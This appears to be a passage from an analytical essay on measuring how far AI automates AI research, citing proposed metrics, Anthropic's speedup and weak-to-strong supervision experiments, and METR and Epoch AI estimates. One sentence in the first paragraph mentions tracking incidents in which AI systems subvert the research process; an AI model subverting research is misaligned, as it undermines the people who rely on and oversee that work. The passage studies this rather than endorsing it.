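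In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed a set of measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, because existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and may not reflect real gains. Companies would track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power, and how much of their research spending goes on capital rather than labour. They would also survey staff, run randomised trials comparing people and AI, and record incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process. Chan and colleagues warn that no single measure is enough.

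Most of these track how far AI has replaced people, which is a cause of compression, not compression itself. The randomised trials come closest to providing the missing baseline, because some participants do the same task without AI. But a trial can cover a task that takes hours or days, while *s* requires a human-only path for a whole laboratory over years.

Anthropic's own tests show how much Claude's performance depends on the type of work. Claude Opus 4 sped up a small training program by an average of about three times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview by about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Yet Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher in 64 percent of 129 cases, but Anthropic had picked cases in which the researcher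 had taken a wrong turn.

A project Anthropic published in April 2026 came closer to testing invention. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of that gap in roughly a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that companies deploy.

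This division of labour, which one Anthropic employee described, is compatible with METR's estimate, because a company can double its pace if people have the ideas and AI tests them quickly. But Chan and colleagues' 17 months begin only once AI can do everything, including choosing the problems. The index of capabilities, the main basis for METR's estimate, may not show when that happens. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, its staff gave six models real tasks from their own jobs in November. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard the staff expect of employees.
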